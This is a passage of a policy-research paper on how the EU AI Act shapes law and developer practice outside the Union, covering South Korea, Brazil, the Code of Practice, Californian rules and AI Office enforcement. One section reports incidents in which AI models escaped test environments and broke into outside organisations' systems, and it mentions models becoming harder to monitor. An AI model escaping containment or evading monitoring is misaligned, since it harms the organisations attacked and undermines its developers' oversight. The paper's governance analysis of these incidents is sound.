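Similar categories do not prove that Korean legislators took them from the EU. South Korea's first general AI bill dates from 2021, the same year as the Commission's proposal, so some Korean politicians may have wanted an AI law regardless of the EU's. The Korean definition of an AI system, which refers to inference and to levels of "autonomy and adaptability", is close to that of the OECD, of which South Korea is a member.

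In Park's account, the EU played a large part in South Korea's AI law. South Korea had no single market to harmonise, but it still modelled its law on the AI Act, in a less stringent form. The science ministry wanted to legislate quickly and extend its authority to AI, but it also had to win over activist groups and progressive legislators who wanted strong safeguards. Adopting a European model was faster than designing a law from scratch, and it let the ministry offer its critics something that looked demanding.

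This account supports two of Radaelli's mechanisms. Using a ready-made model to save time is mimetism, and using it to satisfy domestic critics resembles framing. The account gives much less support to the route in Bradford's theory by which exporters that already follow EU rules ask for the same rules at home. It comes from only one scholar, Park, who had argued for amending the law before it took effect. But Korean government grants administered for the same ministry fund Park's research, which makes Park's criticism of the ministry's motives somewhat more credible.

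Park writes that Canada's unsuccessful AI bill also had a serious impact on the Korean law, including its use of the term "high-impact AI". A researcher who counted that term as a translation of "high-risk" would wrongly attribute it to the EU.

European influence might also appear in parliamentary debate. On 17 December 2024 the National Assembly's judiciary committee discussed the combined bill, two weeks after the president had briefly imposed martial law. According to Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Passes Judiciary Committee*, the arguments were about domestic matters. One member objected to the exemption for defence and security, asking whether the state could use AI to track politicians as it had during the recent crisis. Another objected to the ministry's powers of investigation.

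The proposal closest to an EU rule came from a copyright official at the culture ministry, who wanted companies to disclose a list of the data used to train generative AI. The AI Act similarly requires a published summary of training content. A legislator called the official's proposal unacceptable, and the science minister said that the acting prime minister had settled the question that morning.

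The newspaper's short report doesn't mention the EU, but someone in the room still might have. Full minutes of the committees that merged the bills would be much better evidence.

Park argues that after the law passed, the ministry used the decree and guidelines to change the law's logic without amending it. The law was meant to protect the people AI affects, but the new rules mainly protect "users", a group that includes businesses using AI they have bought.

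Under the AI Act, an employer that buys a program to rank job applicants is a deployer with duties of its own, and the rules are there to protect the applicants. Under the Korean rules, as Park reads them, an employer in Busan that buys such a program is one of the users whom the developer must protect, even though the employer decides what to do with the ranking. The presidential council on AI strategy has since called for amendments to fix such problems, a change that does not show up in a comparison limited to the statute.

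### Brazil's bill after three years

Brazil's Chamber of Deputies passed an AI bill in 2021 that consisted mostly of principles and left the details to regulators in each sector. The Senate wanted something stronger and appointed a commission of legal experts, who delivered a new draft in December 2022. The Senate's president introduced it as Bill 2338 in May 2023.

The new bill was much closer to the AI Act. It banned systems that pose an "excessive risk", such as those that manipulate people into harming themselves, and listed high-risk uses that required an impact assessment. It also drew on Brazilian law. Its cap on fines, 50 million reais per infringement, was the same as in the country's data protection law. Its chapter on the rights of affected people went further than the AI Act.

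The Senate approved an amended version in December 2024. Senators had removed social media recommendation algorithms from the high-risk list and kept a section requiring AI companies to pay for using copyrighted works. Neither decision brought the bill closer to the EU's text, which leaves payment to copyright law. The bill then went to the Chamber of Deputies, where it was still in committee at the end of July 2026, according to Schwab and colleagues.

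Between the bills of 2021 and 2023, Brazilian legislators moved from general principles to levels of risk, as the EU had proposed in April 2021. The timing and the commission's consultation of foreign specialists are consistent with European influence. They would also be consistent with lesson-drawing, if the experts compared several models and thought the European one solved Brazil's problem best. For serious incidents, for instance, the bill leaves the reporting period to a sectoral authority, which has not set one, instead of following the EU's deadlines.

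While the general bill was pending, other Brazilian institutions made binding rules. In 2025 the National Council of Justice, which administers the courts, issued a resolution on AI in the judiciary. It requires audits of impact assessments and a report within 72 hours when generative AI causes an adverse event. Schwab and colleagues count this as the only complete reporting duty outside the EU, with a recipient, a trigger, a deadline and a consequence. The GDPR also sets a 72-hour deadline, for reporting data breaches, but the AI Act has no deadline of that length. If the Council borrowed the deadline from Europe at all, it probably took it from the GDPR.

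Brazil's electoral court has also made rules on synthetic campaign material. Because of these sectoral rules, Brazil has more binding provisions than any other jurisdiction in the survey except the EU. But the rules bind courts and campaigns, and do not require a developer that sells a model in Brazil to evaluate it.

### Six other countries

**Vietnam** passed an AI law in December 2025, which took effect on 1 March 2026. According to Park's summary, it replaced AI provisions in another law that had applied for only two months. The new law sorts systems into high, medium and low risk and requires a conformity assessment for some high-risk systems. Both ideas are in the AI Act. Conformity assessment is fairly specific, so its inclusion may suggest borrowing, but it is also a common tool of product regulation that Vietnam already used for other goods.

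**Kazakhstan** has had an AI law in force since January 2026. It too has levels of risk, but it also bans practices such as manipulation and social scoring, and these bans resemble the EU's far more than anything in the Korean law does. They are also easy to adopt in a country where few companies sell such systems. Their wording alone is therefore weak evidence of how the government will treat its own use of AI, which is the more important question in a state with weak courts and a powerful executive.

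In **Chile**, the Chamber of Deputies approved a general AI bill, which is now before the Senate. An expert consulted by Schwab and colleagues said that the government's text was closely modelled on the AI Act, and that academics, companies and civil society had all opposed it at public hearings. Two experts said that the government that took office in March 2026 had not supported the bill. The Chilean case is therefore poor evidence that companies press their own legislatures to adopt EU law. In practice, though, chatbots on Chilean commercial websites began to identify themselves as AI after the national consumer agency recommended it. The AI Act has a similar rule, but a consumer agency could have thought of this without it.

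**Canada** has no general AI statute and shows little sign of attempting one again. Its bill lapsed in January 2025, although South Korea still uses the bill's term "high-impact". In its 2026 strategy, the government promises to expand its AI safety institute, which has no enforcement powers. A Canadian expert told Schwab and colleagues that the government preferred to regulate by sector because it wanted to commercialise AI. The same expert thought the country's voluntary code had little influence because the major frontier developers had not signed it.

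**Japan** enacted an AI law in June 2025, but mainly to promote the technology. The principles in the official English version, Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025), stress Japan's research capacity and the competitiveness of its industries. Japan otherwise relies on guidance. A 2026 guideline on public procurement requires tests of generative AI before government bodies use it and again after a major model update. It binds only companies that sell to the government, but a Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies take ministry guidance to mean "obey". If so, a count of binding laws understates how much Japan regulates, though nothing suggests that Japan does so because of the EU.

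The **United Kingdom** had no general AI law as of July 2026. The survey lists 12 binding UK provisions, all in laws on online safety and on crime and policing, and none imposes a duty on GPAI model providers. The UK's AI Security Institute tests some of the world's most capable models, but it has no statutory mandate and developers take part by agreement. Britain left the EU before the Commission proposed the AI Act, and its approach is one of the clearest alternatives to the Act.

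Kenya's and Nigeria's bills are also among the most demanding in the survey. Along with Brazil's and Chile's, they are the only texts outside the EU that would require providers to do all three of the following: assess risks, evaluate their systems and report incidents. None of the four had passed by July 2026. Schwab and colleagues wonder whether countries with smaller AI industries propose stricter rules, but they don't claim to have shown it. A government with no large developer to protect may find it easier to propose a strict law, though it may also have more trouble staffing the authority that would enforce it.

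### How people abroad talk about the Act

Radaelli's definition also covers domestic debate, where a rule can have effects before any parliament votes on it. In *Europe's Role in Global AI Governance*, Escalante Block studies such debate through press coverage of the Act in Australia, Singapore and India from 2023 to 2025. The study uses claims-making analysis, which records who makes a public claim, what it is about and how the speaker justifies it. It examines whether speakers present the EU as a pioneer, a protectionist or an outside force that shapes their own country's choices.

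The three countries are a sensible choice because none has a general AI law on the EU's model. If the Act features in their debates, it has had some effect that a search for similar statutes would miss. Escalante Block argues that the Act has done much to reinforce the EU's ambition to set international standards. Having that ambition doesn't show that the EU has influence, and press coverage is an imperfect guide to both. Newspapers print the claims their editors find interesting, and a minister can praise the EU in an interview and ignore it when drafting a law. The coverage would be more informative alongside a count of how often the same speakers cite American, Chinese or British policy.

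In *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (October 2026), Okoro and Radeljić combine legal analysis with invented business scenarios to compare South Africa, Nigeria, Kenya and Egypt. They might ask, for example, what a credit-scoring company would have to do if it served an EU bank from Lagos, Nairobi, Johannesburg or Cairo. Using the same scenarios in each country makes the comparison consistent, but it can't show what companies or legislators there have done.

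The paper is more useful where it distinguishes between kinds of exposure. A company may fall under the Act directly, or it may only have a European customer whose contract requires test results and audits. It may also be unable to win European business without such evidence, or face questions from its own regulator. A Kenyan supplier could thus adopt parts of the Act because of a contract while Kenya's parliament was still debating a bill. Okoro and Radeljić support this mostly by analogy with the GDPR and financial regulation, so it remains a plausible expectation. They also overstate the urgency by dating important high-risk requirements to August 2026 and overlooking their postponement.

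### Borrowed words, borrowed duties and working institutions

Musthafa and Arundhati conclude in *Artificial Intelligence Governance Beyond Borders* that some countries have adopted the EU AI Act's provisions and that ASEAN has included elements of the Act in policy documents. They compare legal texts, which is a good way to find shared wording. Finding out whether a country has also taken on the duties requires checking whether the text binds anyone, and then whether an authority applies it.

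The table separates these steps. The outcomes in the last column are Radaelli's, applied to countries he did not have in mind.

| Country | Vocabulary close to the Act's | Similar duties in force | Institution at work | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | High-impact AI, by way of Canada | Risk management, human oversight, labelling | Ministry, with most fines on hold | Absorption |
| Brazil | Levels of risk, in a bill | None under the bill | Courts and electoral authority, under their own rules | Inertia in general AI law |
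| Vietnam | Levels of risk | Conformity assessment | Too early to judge | Absorption, provisionally |
| Kazakhstan | Levels of risk | Bans on some practices | Too early to judge | Absorption, provisionally |
| Chile | Levels of risk, in a bill | None under the bill | Consumer agency, through a recommendation | Inertia |
| Canada | High-impact AI, in a lapsed bill | None under the bill | Safety institute without enforcement powers | Weak retrenchment |
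| Japan | Little | None traceable to the Act | Ministries, through guidance and procurement | Inertia |
| United Kingdom | Little | None traceable to the Act | Security institute that tests by agreement | Inertia |

As with Switzerland, "inertia" doesn't mean that the Japanese and British governments have been idle.

South Korea is the hardest case to classify. It fits absorption, because it has a new statute and new duties but the government's main aim is still to build up its AI industry. The ministry kept the risk classes and most of the duties, which counts against retrenchment, although it has moved the rules away from the logic of the Act that inspired them. The amendments now under discussion could move the law in either direction.

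Canada fits retrenchment only loosely. Its bill died when Parliament was prorogued, and the policy change became visible only when the government did not reintroduce the bill.

In Brazil, public policy shows what Radaelli calls inertia, because the general AI bill has not become law. Beliefs and ways of talking, another part of his grid, have changed more, since legislators who once debated broad principles now argue about which systems belong on the high-risk list. This change is probably absorption, and perhaps the beginning of transformation.

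Mimetism has the most support of Radaelli's mechanisms, but the evidence explains why the government copied only in South Korea. For Vietnam and Kazakhstan, the evidence is little more than a resemblance between texts. Coercion was not involved in any of the eight cases. Regulatory competition may have reduced the Act's influence in Canada, where a wish to commercialise AI made strict rules less attractive.

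South Korea and Chile offer little support for Bradford's legislative route. Park attributes South Korea's law mainly to a ministry and its critics, and companies in Chile opposed a bill modelled on the Act. Exporters have had little reason so far to lobby for similar high-risk rules at home, because they don't yet have to comply with the Act's high-risk rules in Europe, though that could change after December 2027.

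## AI developers based outside the Union

Developers of GPAI models already have duties under the Act, unlike exporters of high-risk systems, so they are the first foreign companies whose response to rules in force can be studied. These duties are a case of coercion in Radaelli's sense. It is harder to tell whether the Act has changed what developers do, because they were already doing some of what it requires and California now has similar requirements.

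### Sixteen months under the Act

Suppose a developer in San Francisco plans to train a model using more than 10^25 operations, the threshold above which EU law presumes systemic risk. The dates below are invented, but the intervals between them come from the Act and the safety chapter of the Code of Practice (online as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*).

| Date | What happens | What the developer must do | Source |
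|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | It learns that the model will pass the threshold | Notify the Commission by 15 March | Act |
| 15 March | It notifies | Settle its safety framework by 12 April and send it to the AI Office, unredacted, within five business days | Code |
| April to June | Training continues | Run quick evaluations at points set in advance | Code |
| 1 July | It releases the model in the EU | Have the technical documentation, copyright policy and training-data summary ready | Act |
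| 1 July | The same release | Finish a full risk assessment and send a Model Report to the AI Office | Code |
| 10 September | It learns that the model took part in a serious cyberattack | Report by 15 September, then at least every four weeks | Code |
| 20 October | It resolves the incident | Send a final report by 19 December | Code |
| 1 January | Six months have passed since release | Update the Model Report, if this is still one of its best models and has changed | Code |
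| 1 July | A year has passed since release | Reassess the safety framework | Code |

Developers can give notification before training ends because they reserve computing power months ahead and know roughly how much they will use. The compute threshold for counting as a GPAI model is a hundred times lower than the one for notification. Steptoe's *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable*, a law firm's summary, gives the AI Office's rule of thumb that a model qualifies if it was trained with more than 10^23 operations and can generate language or turn text into images or video.

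The training-data summary is the only document due at release that is public. Under the AI Office's template, developers list the main data sets, describe licensed, user and synthetic data in general terms, and name the websites that supplied most of the scraped text (for a large company, the top 10% of domains by volume). The template doesn't require them to list individual works, so a novelist could learn that a developer scraped a certain e-book site but not whether her novel was in the data.

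To assess risk, the developer identifies systemic risks, estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, and decides whether the result is acceptable. If it isn't, the developer adds protections and repeats the assessment. Every signatory must examine four risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation. For each risk, it defines measurable levels of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. It must also leave a safety margin, since tests can miss what a model can do.

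The developer writes the criteria for acceptable risk. The AI Office receives the developer's reasoning and can challenge it, but the Code sets no numerical limit.

The developer names the attackers its security is meant to withstand, including its own staff, and protects the model against them until it deletes the model or publishes the weights. This commitment lapses if anyone can already download a more capable model, because a thief would then gain little by stealing the weaker one.

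### What the Code adds to the Act

The Code turns the Act's general duties on systemic risk into procedures that officials can check. For instance, a Model Report must include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that the AI Office sees more than the examples a company would choose to show.

After releasing a model, a signatory to the Code must also let an adequate number of independent evaluators use it free of charge, including the version with the fewest safety protections, unless the model is similar to or safer than one the signatory has already shown to be safe. The signatory may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it normally cannot delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days.

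Other measures concern the company's organisation. A committee of the board can oversee systemic risk, and a senior manager who isn't responsible for research or products can monitor it. The Code suggests anonymous surveys to find out whether staff feel able to raise concerns. Radaelli's definition covers informal habits like these, which few technology laws address so directly. The measures are probably there because a framework has little effect if nobody in the company has the standing to invoke it.

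### Who signed, and the reasons they gave

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21 full signatories as of September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI from the United States and Cohere from Canada. The list has become shorter since Kroet (2025) reported 26 companies among the first to sign, but the largest American signatories are still on it. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta has not signed.

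The companies explained their positions on the Code in July 2025. Anthropic said the Code was consistent with its existing transparency and safety policies. OpenAI linked its signature to its plans to expand in Europe. Google said it would sign but worried that the Act and the Code could slow AI development in Europe, depart from EU copyright law and expose trade secrets. xAI supported the safety chapter and called the copyright provisions overreach. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, wrote that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

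Statements like these are partly public relations, but they roughly match what one would expect from the idea of fit. Anthropic already had a safety framework much like the one the Code requires, so it would have had little to change. Meta objected to the size of the gap. xAI is harder to explain, because it signed the chapter on which its published practice was thinnest.

Meta is a useful comparison because the Act binds it even though it did not sign. If Meta introduces the same procedures as the signatories at about the same time, signing probably mattered less than the Act.

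### Chinese developers

No major Chinese developer, such as DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot AI, is on the Commission's list. Their absence does not necessarily mean they refused, and they have few duties under the Act for some of their models.

For example, DeepSeek reported that its V3 model, released in December 2024, has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token, so V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU's threshold. If the licence is genuinely open, the open-source exemption means DeepSeek would only have to produce a copyright policy and a training-data summary. The deadline for a model of that age is August 2027. Newer and larger Chinese models may well cross the threshold and would then lose the exemption.

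The AI Office would also have trouble enforcing an order to withdraw a downloadable model. It could stop the developer from offering the model in the EU, but it could not delete the copies already on European servers. A fine would have more effect on a company with European revenue, such as Alibaba, than on one that gives its models away and earns its revenue in China.

The AI Office may also be paying attention to Chinese developers. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported that the Commission wrote to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. The Commission has not named them, so outsiders cannot tell whether any were Chinese. If a Chinese company changes its practice, a researcher will also have to consider China's own rules as a possible cause, since they already require security assessments for many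 public AI services.

### Developers' documents before and after the Code

Most of the large American developers had safety frameworks before the Code. Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, which were later than some, published theirs in February 2025, in time for a deadline they had accepted at the Seoul summit. A researcher studying the Code's influence therefore has to look for changes in what the frameworks contain.

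Google DeepMind made the most telling change in September 2025, two months after the Code appeared, when it added harmful manipulation to the dangers its framework covers. Manipulation, which the company defined as a model's ability to change people's beliefs and behaviour systematically in high-stakes situations, is one of the Code's four compulsory risks. Google's safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, published that November, included tests for it. The company attributed the addition to research on manipulation it had been doing for some time, so the Code may have affected the timing of the addition more than the idea for it.

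OpenAI had moved the other way in April 2025, when it removed persuasion from the capabilities that its Preparedness Framework tracks and said it would handle those risks by other means, such as its usage policies. Three months later it agreed to the Code, which requires signatories to assess manipulation. A signatory can meet that commitment in the framework it sends to the AI Office without changing the one on its website, because the Code requires signatories to publish only summaries, and only where necessary. If a company did this, readers of its public framework would underestimate the Code's effect.

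xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report, and researchers at rival companies criticised it publicly. It signed the safety chapter at the end of that month and published a model card, a short account of the model and its tests, on 20 August. The Act did not yet require anything for Grok 4, because older models have until 2027. The order of events fits EU influence, but the criticism is an equally good explanation.

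System cards (the longer reports that OpenAI and Anthropic publish with new models) are even weaker evidence, because OpenAI published one for GPT-4 in March 2023, before the European Parliament had agreed its position on foundation models. If the cards began to include random samples from each evaluation, that would be better evidence, because the Code's requirement to include them is unusual.

These changes mostly apply worldwide. Google tests a model for manipulation before release, and its staff have the same results wherever the customer is. But the Model Report goes to the AI Office, and no other regulator has a right to see it. The testing therefore tends to spread beyond Europe without the reporting, much as the theory of divisible products predicts.

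### Products that Europeans received late or not at all

Developers have sometimes withheld products from the EU. In July 2024 Meta said that it would withhold its coming multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, because European regulation was unpredictable. When it released Llama 3.2 that September, it did not license the multimodal models to individuals living in the EU or companies based there, and it applied the same restriction to Llama 4 in April 2025. Europeans could still use other companies' products that contained the models.

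Other companies released products in the EU after a delay. Google launched its chatbot Bard there in July 2023, about four months after the American launch, after Ireland's data protection authority raised questions. Apple held back its AI features in 2024, blaming the Digital Markets Act, and brought them to European iPhones the following spring. OpenAI launched its video generator Sora in December 2024 and opened it to EU users at the end of February.

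These cases show that a developer can separate its markets with little effort. Meta needed only a licence clause, and the others simply delayed their releases. But the cases are poor evidence about the AI Act. All of them began before its GPAI duties applied, and where the companies or regulators gave a specific legal reason, it was usually privacy or competition law. They also involved the same product arriving later or under different terms, so they offer little evidence on whether a developer would train a separate model for Europe.

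Delayed EU releases are also easier to notice than changes a developer makes to a model worldwide to suit the EU. Journalists report that a feature is missing in Paris, but customers in Toronto have no earlier version to compare the changed model with. A count of withheld products will therefore tend to exaggerate how much developers separate the EU from other markets.

### What California and New York require of the same companies

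California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, five months after the EU's duties did. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and lawmakers then brought it closer to California's law. It is due to apply from January 2027. Both laws cover most of the American companies that have signed the Code.

| | EU (Act and Code) | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
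| In force | August 2025; fines since August 2026 | January 2026 | Due January 2027 |
| Main duties fall on | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | Developers with models above 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million | Much the same group as in California |
| Safety framework | Full text to the AI Office | Published | Published |
| Report on a new model | Detailed, to the AI Office | Shorter, published | Close to California's |
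| Manipulation as a named risk | Yes | No | No |
| Reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Highest penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Because California's SB 53 favours publication while the EU's law favours confidential reporting, a developer that starts to publish more about its safety work in 2026 is more likely to be responding to California. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate compliance framework and said it was for SB 53, so EU influence is not needed to explain that document.

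Training-data summaries could also be a response to Californian law rather than the EU's. Another state law, AB 2013, has required developers of generative AI to publish a description of their training data since January 2026. xAI, which had declined the Code's chapters on transparency and copyright, sued to stop it. A summary that lists the most-scraped domains follows the EU template. A developer could more easily read California's law than the EU's as allowing a few general paragraphs.

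METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how the two sets of rules can merge. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, wrote this framework for an imaginary developer in August 2025, based mainly on the Code. In November, after California had passed SB 53, METR issued a new version that marks which clauses come from the Code or the Act and which from SB 53. The new version has a section on risks from a company's internal use of its models, a subject on which SB 53 requires regular reports to the state. A developer that adopted the whole text would have one framework for both governments, and without METR's markings an outsider could hardly tell which law each sentence came from.

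SB 53 may help the Code spread. It requires large developers to explain how they incorporate international standards and industry best practices into their frameworks. A company could meet this Californian duty by following the EU's Code and citing it.

| Change | Best rival explanation | Credit to the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Notices and Model Reports for the AI Office | None | Clear, since no other law requires them |
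| Google's rules and tests on manipulation, 2025 | Its own earlier research | Plausible; neither state law names this risk |
| xAI's model card for Grok 4, August 2025 | Public criticism | Possible |
| Anthropic's compliance framework, December 2025 | SB 53, which the company names | Little or none |
| Summaries of training data | AB 2013 | Likely only where they follow the EU template |
| Safety frameworks in general | The companies' own policies and the Seoul summit | Little |

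The best-supported effects are the least surprising, because the law requires reporting to the AI Office. Google's change is more interesting because it altered how the company tests models it sells everywhere, but it is only one case, and the company gives a different reason for it.

### The AI Office's powers and staff

Before August 2026, the Commission depended on developers' goodwill to inspect their models, as The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* pointed out that spring. OpenAI offered access to a new model with strong cybersecurity skills. Anthropic was slower to offer access to Claude Mythos, a similar model. According to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, Anthropic declined to meet members of the European Parliament about Mythos, reportedly because the invitation had come at short notice. It later offered access to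 ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Both companies had signed the Code, so signing it doesn't explain why they behaved differently.

Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now require companies to provide information and can fine them for refusal alone. Since 10 August, a regulation has set out how developers must provide access and how they can defend themselves before the Commission fines them, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

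Under the 3% cap described in Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026), a developer with €20 billion in worldwide turnover risks a fine of up to €600 million. California could claim $1 million for a violation of SB 53. If fear of penalties drives compliance and large companies expect the Commission to use its powers, the EU should matter much more to them than the dates and wording of the two laws suggest.

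Enforcement depends partly on staff. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reported in July that the AI Office had 145 staff, including 38 in its AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance. *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández) cites a parliamentary answer that put the safety unit at over 40, most with technical backgrounds. The Commission has asked for 38 more posts in the 2027 budget.

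The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter wanted 100 people in the safety unit alone. They had assumed only 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties, and warned that hundreds of models could soon pass the compute threshold. They also pointed to Britain's AI Security Institute, which has no law to enforce but pays technical staff well and recruits them from leading developers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff for GPAI supervision by 2030.

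A small office can still supervise a few companies closely, as Chloé Touzet of the campaign group SaferAI urged it to do, but it will rely heavily on what they tell it. The technology commissioner promised more capacity to evaluate models, especially for cybersecurity, in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*, with a target date of 2027.

### The first requests and the summer's break-ins

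The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, writes that the office had been very cooperative until then and now expected companies to have their documents, their representative and either a signed Code or an equivalent in place. Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55. Mätzler's firm represents non-EU providers in the Union, so he has seen the process closely, but he also has an interest in companies taking it seriously. Some developers received no request. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports Virkkunen's explanation that the Commission had already been in close contact with them.

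By then the Commission had two specific incidents to ask about. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude models had broken into three organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Commission officials said both companies had informed them before the news became public, according to Euronext's *EU talks OpenAI Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

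The early warnings are better evidence of EU influence than most of the published documents, because the Code requires signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, while SB 53 may not require a report if the breach harms nobody. SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its own developer in a dangerous way. But officials did not say how soon after discovery the companies had called, and a company expecting bad publicity has its own reasons to call a regulator first.

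The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) relays a report that the AI Office found the two companies' voluntary documents insufficient and sent formal requests for more. The Commission also convened its scientific panel on 9 October for a special meeting on loss of control, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*. In November, Uuk summarised a further round of questions, in which the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and security since. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

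Formal investigations could open in December 2026 or January 2027, according to The Next Web's *EU readies OpenAI and Anthropic probes over agent hacks, Bloomberg reports* (2026). A Commission spokesperson said only that officials were still assessing the replies.

The companies have a serious legal defence, because both break-ins happened during tests and the Act excludes research and testing before release. But the duty to assess systemic risk extends to a model's development, and under the Commission's guidelines, which METR quotes, a model's life begins with its main training run. A model already on sale would be harder to describe as research, even if the company was testing it at the time. The timing may also make the Commission's case harder, because both companies disclosed the first break-ins before it gained the power to fine them, although their duties had applied for a year.

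If the Commission's reading prevails, EU law will require developers in San Francisco to maintain containment during internal tests. Otherwise, much of what they do before release will depend on their own policies and American law.

### What outsiders can observe

A company can publish a strict policy without following it, or follow it in ordinary months but drop it when a rival is about to release a better model. Published policies, ordinary practice and behaviour under competitive pressure are therefore different kinds of evidence, and most research on developers has access only to the published policies.

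| Kind of evidence | What would show a change | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Published policy | New risks in a framework, fuller model cards, data summaries | Anyone |
| Internal routine | Tests at every planned point, incident logs, staff able to stop a release | The company; the AI Office on request; outside evaluators and whistleblowers in part |
| Conduct under pressure | Delaying a profitable model, or reporting an embarrassing incident early | The public occasionally, usually after something has gone wrong |

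Google's new rules on manipulation are published policy, and its Gemini report gives some evidence of routine practice. The summer's break-ins are evidence of conduct. OpenAI and Anthropic had frameworks and evaluations and had signed the Code, but their models still got out of the test environments. That doesn't prove the frameworks were for show, since careful organisations have accidents too. The changes the companies made afterwards would be more informative, and the Commission has asked for information about them.

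The AI Office can't easily check the answers. Uuk also describes an open letter in which civil society groups and researchers warned that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They wanted the EU to verify claims about compute use and test results, among other things. An employee who knows that a claim is false can now report it. According to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*, the whistleblower channel accepts anonymous reports, unlike the two complaint channels.

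The public record so far supports no more than absorption among the signatories. They send new documents to a new regulator, and at least one has widened its tests, but nothing published shows that the EU's rules have changed how they decide whether to release a model. Evidence that could show such a change is in Model Reports, incident reports and replies to the AI Office, which the Act's confidentiality rules protect. Officials in Brussels may therefore know whether the Code has become routine in these companies long before political scientists can find out.

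## Where the comparison with member-state transposition fails

When a member state carries out an EU directive, it leaves a public record of dates, statutes, official letters and sometimes judgments. Research on Europeanisation has relied heavily on these records and on the legal pressure that produces them. Most of the records and much of the pressure are missing outside the Union. However, the member states' own handling of the AI Act is a weaker standard of comparison than the treaties suggest.

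### How the EU enforces transposition

The Commission's case against Germany over the EU's 2019 directive on whistleblowers shows the usual steps in enforcing a directive. Member states had until 17 December 2021 to pass national laws and notify the Commission of them, and Germany missed the deadline. In January 2022 the Commission sent Germany a letter of formal notice, which is a request for an explanation. In July it sent a reasoned opinion, which set out the breach and gave Germany a last chance to correct it. In early 2023 the Commission took the case to the Court of Justice. Germany's law came into force that July, but in March 2025 the Court ordered Germany to pay €34 million for the delay.

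Article 258 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union gives the Commission this power. Article 259 lets one member state bring a case against another, though governments rarely do. Under Article 260, the Court can normally fine a state only after ruling against it once and finding that it has still not complied. But if a state fails to notify the Commission of its measures to transpose a directive, the Court can fine it in the first judgment, as it did with Germany.

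National courts are also part of the system. Under Article 267, a court in Gdańsk that is unsure what an EU rule means can ask the Court of Justice, and a court of last instance generally must. The answer guides courts in every member state. People can sue a state for losses they suffer because it failed to transpose a directive. The Court recognised that right in 1991, after Italy had failed to protect the wages of workers whose employers became insolvent.

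The Commission publishes each state's results in its Single Market Scoreboard. The transposition deficit is the share of single-market directives for which a state has not notified complete national measures by the deadline. If 1,000 directives are due and a state has not notified complete measures for 12 of them, its deficit is 1.2%, above the 1% limit that EU leaders set in 2007. A separate conformity deficit covers directives that the Commission thinks a state has transposed incorrectly.

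Member states often transpose directives late. The Brussels Times' *EU targets majority of member states for missed deadlines on key reforms* (2026) reported in September that the Commission had sent letters of formal notice to all 27 states over industrial pollution, 26 over hydrogen and gas markets, and 18 over the right to repair. Only Italy had notified the Commission on time that it had fully transposed the gas rules. But the Commission sent the letters within about three months of the deadlines, and each government had two months to reply.

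### Member states are late with the AI Act too

The AI Act needs no transposition, but each member state had to name its authorities by 2 August 2025. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that most states were behind schedule a week before the deadline, though the task should have been fairly easy. As the Future of Life Institute's *The AI Act* explains, a state can appoint any kind of public entity.

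How far member states have caught up depends on what one counts. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a European Parliament briefing, is the source of the figure most often repeated. It found that the Commission's public list contained contact points for eight of the 27 states in March 2026. Gao later reported that only eight states had notified the Commission, which is a slightly different claim. The list, on the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, leaves out some countries that had already passed laws.

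On 17 June 2026 the Future of Life Institute counted nine states that had designated both kinds of authority the Act requires, including Finland, Hungary and Malta, none of which was on the Commission's list. Another 12 had partly done so, and six had designated none. In September, *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) identified 72 authorities across the EU and the EEA. The law firm CMS, in *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, even concludes that the states met their duty to notify. Its figure of around 2,000 presumably includes bodies that already police other products.

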